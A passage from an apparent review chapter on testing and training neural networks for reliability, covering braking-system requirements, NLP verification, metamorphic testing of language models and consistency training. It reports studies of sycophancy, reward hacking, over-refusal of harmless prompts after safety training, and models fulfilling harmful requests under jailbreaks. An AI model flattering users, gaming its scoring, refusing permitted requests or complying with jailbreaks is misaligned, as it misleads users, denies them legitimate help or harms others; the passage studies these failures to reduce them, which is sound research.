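This expresses a rule that nobody could write in terms of pixels, and an existing verifier can check it once the two networks are joined. But the property is only as reliable as g. If g misses a sign, f can miss it too without violating the property. If g detects a sign in meaningless noise, the verifier reports a violation that does not matter. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data and preferably with a different design. This makes shared errors less likely but cannot rule them out, which is also true of tests that compare several networks.

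### Requirements from the whole system

For a perception network, it is often easier to say what the whole machine must do. Seshia and colleagues use the example of automatic emergency braking. A camera feeds a network that detects obstacles, and a controller uses its output to operate the brakes. The requirement for the car is

always: if the car is moving, then its distance to any obstacle is greater than Δ

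where Δ is now a minimum safe distance in metres. The formula mentions neither pixels nor labels, and an engineer can check it in a simulator.

It also shows which errors matter, whereas robust accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and takes half a second to react, and Δ is 2 metres. The car travels 10 metres while reacting and 25 while braking, so the network must detect a stationary obstacle from at least 37 metres away. If the obstacle comes into view at 80 metres and the camera takes 30 pictures per second, the network has about 64 chances to detect it. Missing it in most of them may do no harm, but missing it in all 64, because of fog or an unusual paint colour, causes a crash, even if the network's average error rate is only 1%.

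The next step would be to turn the requirement for the car into a property of the network, which could then serve as a test oracle or a training loss. Daggitt and colleagues did this for a simulated car in a crosswind, but its network received two position readings, so a limit on its output was easy to state. With a camera, the property would have to define which images contain an obstacle within 37 metres, which is the task the engineers trained the network to do. Seshia and colleagues can derive limits on the inputs worth examining, such as the range of distances and speeds at which an error could cause a collision. They say these limits guide the search for counterexamples and are not a specification for the network.

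## Can language models be tested and trained this way?

An ε-ball works for images because every point in it, once clipped to valid pixel values, is an image. Before a network processes a sentence, a program converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding, which ideally lies close to the embeddings of sentences with similar meanings. An ε-ball around an embedding contains infinitely many points, but almost none of them represents a sentence. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the only valid sentence in the ball may be the one at its centre.

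In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured how serious this is. They trained small networks to recognise one kind of sentence, either medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. They placed an ε-cube around each such sentence in the training data and ran a verifier on every cube. Then they reworded the sentences automatically and counted how many new versions fell inside any cube.

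| Sentences | ε | Cubes proved | Reworded sentences inside a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.005 | 97.86% | 10 of 11,209 |
| Medical questions | 0.05 | 5.00% | 3,194 of 11,209 |
| "Are you a robot?" | 0.005 | 88.67% | 2,821 of 144,500 |
| "Are you a robot?" | 0.05 | 0.00% | 55,592 of 144,500 |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no rewordings. Each embedding has 30 numbers, so making a cube ten times wider multiplies its volume by 10³⁰. Even the wider cubes miss most of the rewordings, and the verifier can prove robustness for almost none of these cubes.

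Regions built from sentences with the same meaning work better. Casadio and colleagues embedded each sentence with several rewordings and drew the smallest box around them, rotated to fit more tightly. The verifier proved robustness for more of these boxes, and they contained more unseen rewordings. Running PGD inside the boxes during training made the networks even easier to verify. But the rewordings must keep the original meaning. When the language model Vicuna rephrased a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. A proof for a box that contains both sentences would guarantee a wrong answer to the second.

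These networks have two layers and sort sentences into two classes. Large language models have billions of parameters and write free text, so such proofs are infeasible for them. Testers therefore usually state the property as a relation between prompts.

### Two relations in full

A metamorphic relation for a language model f has the form

if R(x₁, x₂) then S(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where R states how the two prompts are related and S states how the answers must be related. R takes over the role of the ε-ball.

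The first relation is that if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁). *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, gives an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether the statement that a man was performing followed from the statement that he was playing, contradicted it, or did neither. GPT-4 correctly answered "neutral", since he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it answered that the second statement followed from the first.

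Under the second relation, if x₂ is x₁ with an unrelated sentence added at the end, then f(x₂) must mean the same as f(x₁). Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the prompt asks for the year. Adding "The bakery sells fresh bread on Sundays" to the end of the passage must not change the answer.

Other relations allow or require a particular change in the answer. If a tester replaces one person's name with another, the answer may change only in the name. If a tester negates a statement, the answer usually has to change.

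Whether a relation that looks safe actually holds can depend on the type of output the model returns. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should leave the label "positive" unchanged. Cho and colleagues warn that if the model returns a numerical score instead, a similar change, from "great" to "superb", may rightly raise it.

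### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations and implemented 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all released before 2025, on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, comparing two statements, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two things in a text. For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts from a labelled data set. About 18% of the resulting 561,267 tests failed.

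GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, Llama 18% and Hermes 21%. The choice of relation mattered far more than the choice of model. Two relations almost never failed, while one failed in 80% of cases. This relation swaps two things whose relationship has a direction, such as parent and child, and requires the answer to reverse.

The tests did not require the labels, but the labels made it possible to compare the tests with ordinary scoring. The table gives approximate average shares.

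| | Original answer matches the label | Original answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation fails | 11% | 10% |

The relations flagged only about a quarter (10 of 37) of the original answers that did not match their labels. Most of the rest were presumably stable wrong answers, which comparing a model with itself cannot detect. The 27% figure probably overstates how common these errors are, because several answers can be right in the relationship task. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a label that lists only one of them makes the other look like an error. The figure was 57% in that task and between 13% and 23% in the other three.

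The 11%, where the relation failed although the original answer was right, can include real errors as well as false alarms, because the label applies only to the original prompt. If the two answers really differ and the alteration preserved the meaning, the second answer is wrong, and a test set containing only the original prompt would never have exposed it. GPT-4's error with the paraphrase is an example.

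Some of the 11% are false alarms. In the manual check mentioned earlier, 62% of the failures were real. If that rate applied to this group, about 7% of all tests would have found a real fault that the labels missed. This is only a rough estimate, because the reviewers sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation rather than at random from all failures.

Bad alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. One program that was supposed to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question about Chile hard to understand. Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. For free text, Cho and colleagues embedded both answers and treated them as equivalent if their similarity exceeded 0.8. This rule often failed to match two answers that said in different words that the answer was unknown. It also missed real faults, because the threshold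 they chose kept only 75% of the true failures in a trial sample.

Language models are also harder to test because they can give different answers to the same prompt. To measure the effect, Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times. About 62% failed in at least six runs, and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems optimistic, since about 38% failed in five runs or fewer. Running each original prompt twice would show how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

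Repeating a test does not reliably separate real faults from false alarms either, because a garbled question stays garbled in every run. Among the failures that people had checked, 21% of the real ones recurred in every run, compared with 46% of those caused by a bad alteration.

### What testers do now

The survey by Zheng and colleagues covers 93 studies, most of them from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Testers now use metamorphic relations to look for invented facts, unequal treatment of demographic groups and unreliable program code. In the fairness tests, a tester changes a demographic detail that should not affect the answer. Testers check single models and also whole systems, including chatbots, systems that look up documents before answering, and agents that carry out tasks with software tools.

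Testers also use language models to propose relations from a program's documentation, write the altered prompts and the test code, and in some systems run the whole cycle of testing and refinement. This saves labour, but a model that writes the alterations can introduce errors. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to make their more complex alterations while also testing it, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

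Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition, so any violation indicates a fault. This is true for a squaring program. Cho and colleagues describe a relation as a guideline, which is more realistic for language because "paraphrase" and "same meaning" have no exact definition.

A search can find failures faster than random rewording. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a language model to paraphrase questions so that another model answers them wrongly. If a paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, a judge model compares the resulting answer with the correct one and scores the error as 0, 1 or 2. The reward is zero if the score is 0, and otherwise it is the score plus a reward for preserving the meaning. This resembles a PGD search, with the requirement to keep the meaning replacing the projection back into the ball. Unlike a purely metamorphic test, it needs the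 correct answers.

### Teaching a model to ignore the alteration

Consistency training uses such a relation as a training objective, teaching a language model to answer an altered prompt as it answers the plain one. It has mainly been used against sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion, and jailbreaks, where someone gets the model to comply with a harmful request by framing it as role-play or in some other way.

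Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the output-based version:

1. Give the model a plain question and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a remark to the question suggesting a randomly chosen answer.
3. Train the model to produce the saved response to the altered question.

The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for generating text,

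−ln p_θ(y | altered prompt)

where y is the saved response and p_θ is the probability that the model assigns to it. Nobody has to know the correct answer. As in standard robustness, the reference is the network's own output on the original input. Because the saved response stays fixed during training, a model cannot reduce this loss by giving the same reply to every question.

Chua and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 and measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. When the prompt did so by suggesting the answer, the training reduced this excess from 23 to 3 percentage points on new tasks, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own answers to plain questions. Across eight other kinds of misleading prompt not used in training, the average excess fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control.

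The model did not improve on every measure. Its answers still varied as much between paraphrases of a question as the control's did. When it had to choose the better of two texts, it still changed its choice about half the time if their order changed. Accuracy on plain questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control lost about as much. Accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes exactly, because the model had learned to disregard part of a prompt and sometimes disregarded a part that mattered.

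Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that acts inside the network. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and each layer updates a list of numbers, or activations, for every token. The activation-based loss is the average over layers l and token positions t of

‖h_θ(altered prompt; t, l) − h_θ₀(plain prompt; t, l)‖²

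where h stands for the activations and θ₀ for the parameters before training. It covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching all positions made training unstable. The loss uses no responses at all. It asks for the same internal state just before the model begins to answer.

The table shows results for two models. Irpan and colleagues trained separate versions against sycophancy (the first two columns of figures) and jailbreaks (the last two).

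| Model and training | Avoids a suggested wrong answer | Accuracy on plain questions | Fulfils harmful requests under attack | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Output-based | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Activation-based | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Output-based | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
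| Activation-based | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

The output-based loss is much stronger against jailbreaks, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of 105 harmless prompts. These prompts were chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such prompts with proper answers would solve the problem, but they did not try it. They also conclude that the two losses work equally well against sycophancy, which is true of Gemma but not of Gemini, where the activation-based loss gained only 0.7 points, within the margin of error, and lost 2.5 points of accuracy.

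Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that the best loss depends on the type of failure. Losses on internal states work well when the failure comes from a misleading phrase added to a prompt. The output-based loss works better when the failure develops over a long answer or conversation, as when Gemma models give distressed-sounding replies after a user repeatedly rejects their answers.

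Training against one failure can also worsen another. Output-based training against the distressed replies nearly eliminated them in Gemma 3 27B, but raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. They also report that training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy by more than half. The same training did not reduce jailbreaks in that experiment (49% before, 51% after), although Irpan and colleagues had achieved a large reduction in the same model. The effect seems to depend heavily on the training data and the attacks.

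### What if the plain answer is wrong?

Consistency training trains a model to repeat the answer it gives to the plain question, whatever that answer's quality. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 plain questions correctly, but only 60 when a user suggests a wrong answer. Perfect consistency would raise the 60 to 80. It would also make the model repeat its other 20 errors, even when the user suggested the right answer. Some of the random suggestions in Chua and colleagues' training are correct, so the training can teach the model to ignore a valid correction.

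For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only requests that the model refused in plain form but fulfilled in altered form. They warn that training without such a filter could make a model consistently unsafe. Someone must judge the plain answers to apply the filter, so the method still needs some labels.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained language models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. On average, it rose by 10.0 percentage points with the output-based loss and by 18.8 with the activation-based one. Irpan and colleagues' models mostly gave sound answers to plain prompts, but these models were often sycophantic on plain prompts too, so the training reproduced their sycophancy.

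The same two losses reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 48.5 and 55.2 points. Africa and Mani's explanation is that sycophantic answers follow a stable pattern of agreement and praise, which consistency reinforces, while reward hacking takes many forms. Part of the reduction may have little to do with consistency, because training the models on their own most likely answers also reduced reward hacking, though by less. That training left sycophancy almost unchanged.

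These cases are artificial, and the danger may be smaller for finished chatbots. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama models without instruction training but hardly changed in those with it. Africa and Mani still recommend removing sycophancy first and repeating the safety tests after consistency training.

Answers can also be out of date. A new model trained on an older model's answers may inherit the older model's limitations. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy on answers from GPT-3.5 reduced its accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. Fresh answers avoided this drop, and they automatically follow the developer's current rules. The advantage was less clear for jailbreaks, where the older answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much closer predecessor. The model trained on these older answers fulfilled more harmful requests than the one trained on fresh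 answers (11.2% against 2.9%) but answered more of the harmless ones (87.5% against 73.1%).

Fresh answers don't help if the model's knowledge is outdated. If it names a minister who has since resigned, consistency training would teach it to repeat that answer for every rewording of the question. The answer should change if a prompt mentions the resignation. Treating that mention as an irrelevant addition would be the same error as using an ε-ball so large that it includes inputs with different correct answers.

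### Relations as rewards

Output-based consistency training needs a plain prompt to supply the reference answer, but some relations have no such prompt. For example, a multiple-choice question always presents its options in some order, and no order is neutral. Chua and colleagues give this as a reason why their method could not remove the bias caused by option order.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem. The model generates several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a general score for any relation, which is 0 if the relation holds between the answers and −1 if it fails.

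*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) applies this idea to the order of options. When a model has to choose the better of two candidates, it sees them in both orders. Each answer earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if not, plus λ if the two choices agree or minus λ if they differ. (Small rewards for length and format come on top.)

The weight λ matters here as much as it does in property-driven training. A model that is wrong in both orders scores −1 + λ per answer, while one that is right in only one order averages −λ. If λ is greater than 0.5, the model that is wrong in both orders scores higher.

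Some methods reward agreement alone. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes methods that sample many solutions to a problem and reward the model when their final answers agree, then extends the idea across languages. These methods don't require known correct answers, but they give the full reward even when every sample reaches the same wrong answer. They can work only if the model's most common answer is usually right.

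Without a fixed reference or a reward for accuracy, training can also produce the constant output described earlier. To prevent this, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a second loss that rewards correct answers to yes-or-no questions about medical images. Pres and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a model's answers are so cautious that they never contradict one another. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, and leave open when consistency makes a model more reliable and when it makes it too rigid.

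A reward can also keep one side of the relation fixed. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trains models that check a text against a list of rules. Such a judge may find that a text breaks a rule when given only that rule, yet approve the text when given the whole list. The reward compares the verdict on the list with single-rule verdicts recorded before training, and a penalty discourages changes to the model's single-rule verdicts. Ordinary training on consistent examples had worked poorly because the examples took a lot of computation to produce and the improvement did not carry over well to new cases. The recorded verdicts serve as the standard, so any errors in them pass into the verdict on the whole list.

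*Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the rules it states about its own behaviour correctly predict what it does, and training can change either the rules or the behaviour. If a model says it refuses a certain kind of request but then complies, training can make it refuse or make the stated rule more permissive. Both changes earn the reward, so an engineer who wants the model to refuse has to specify that separately.
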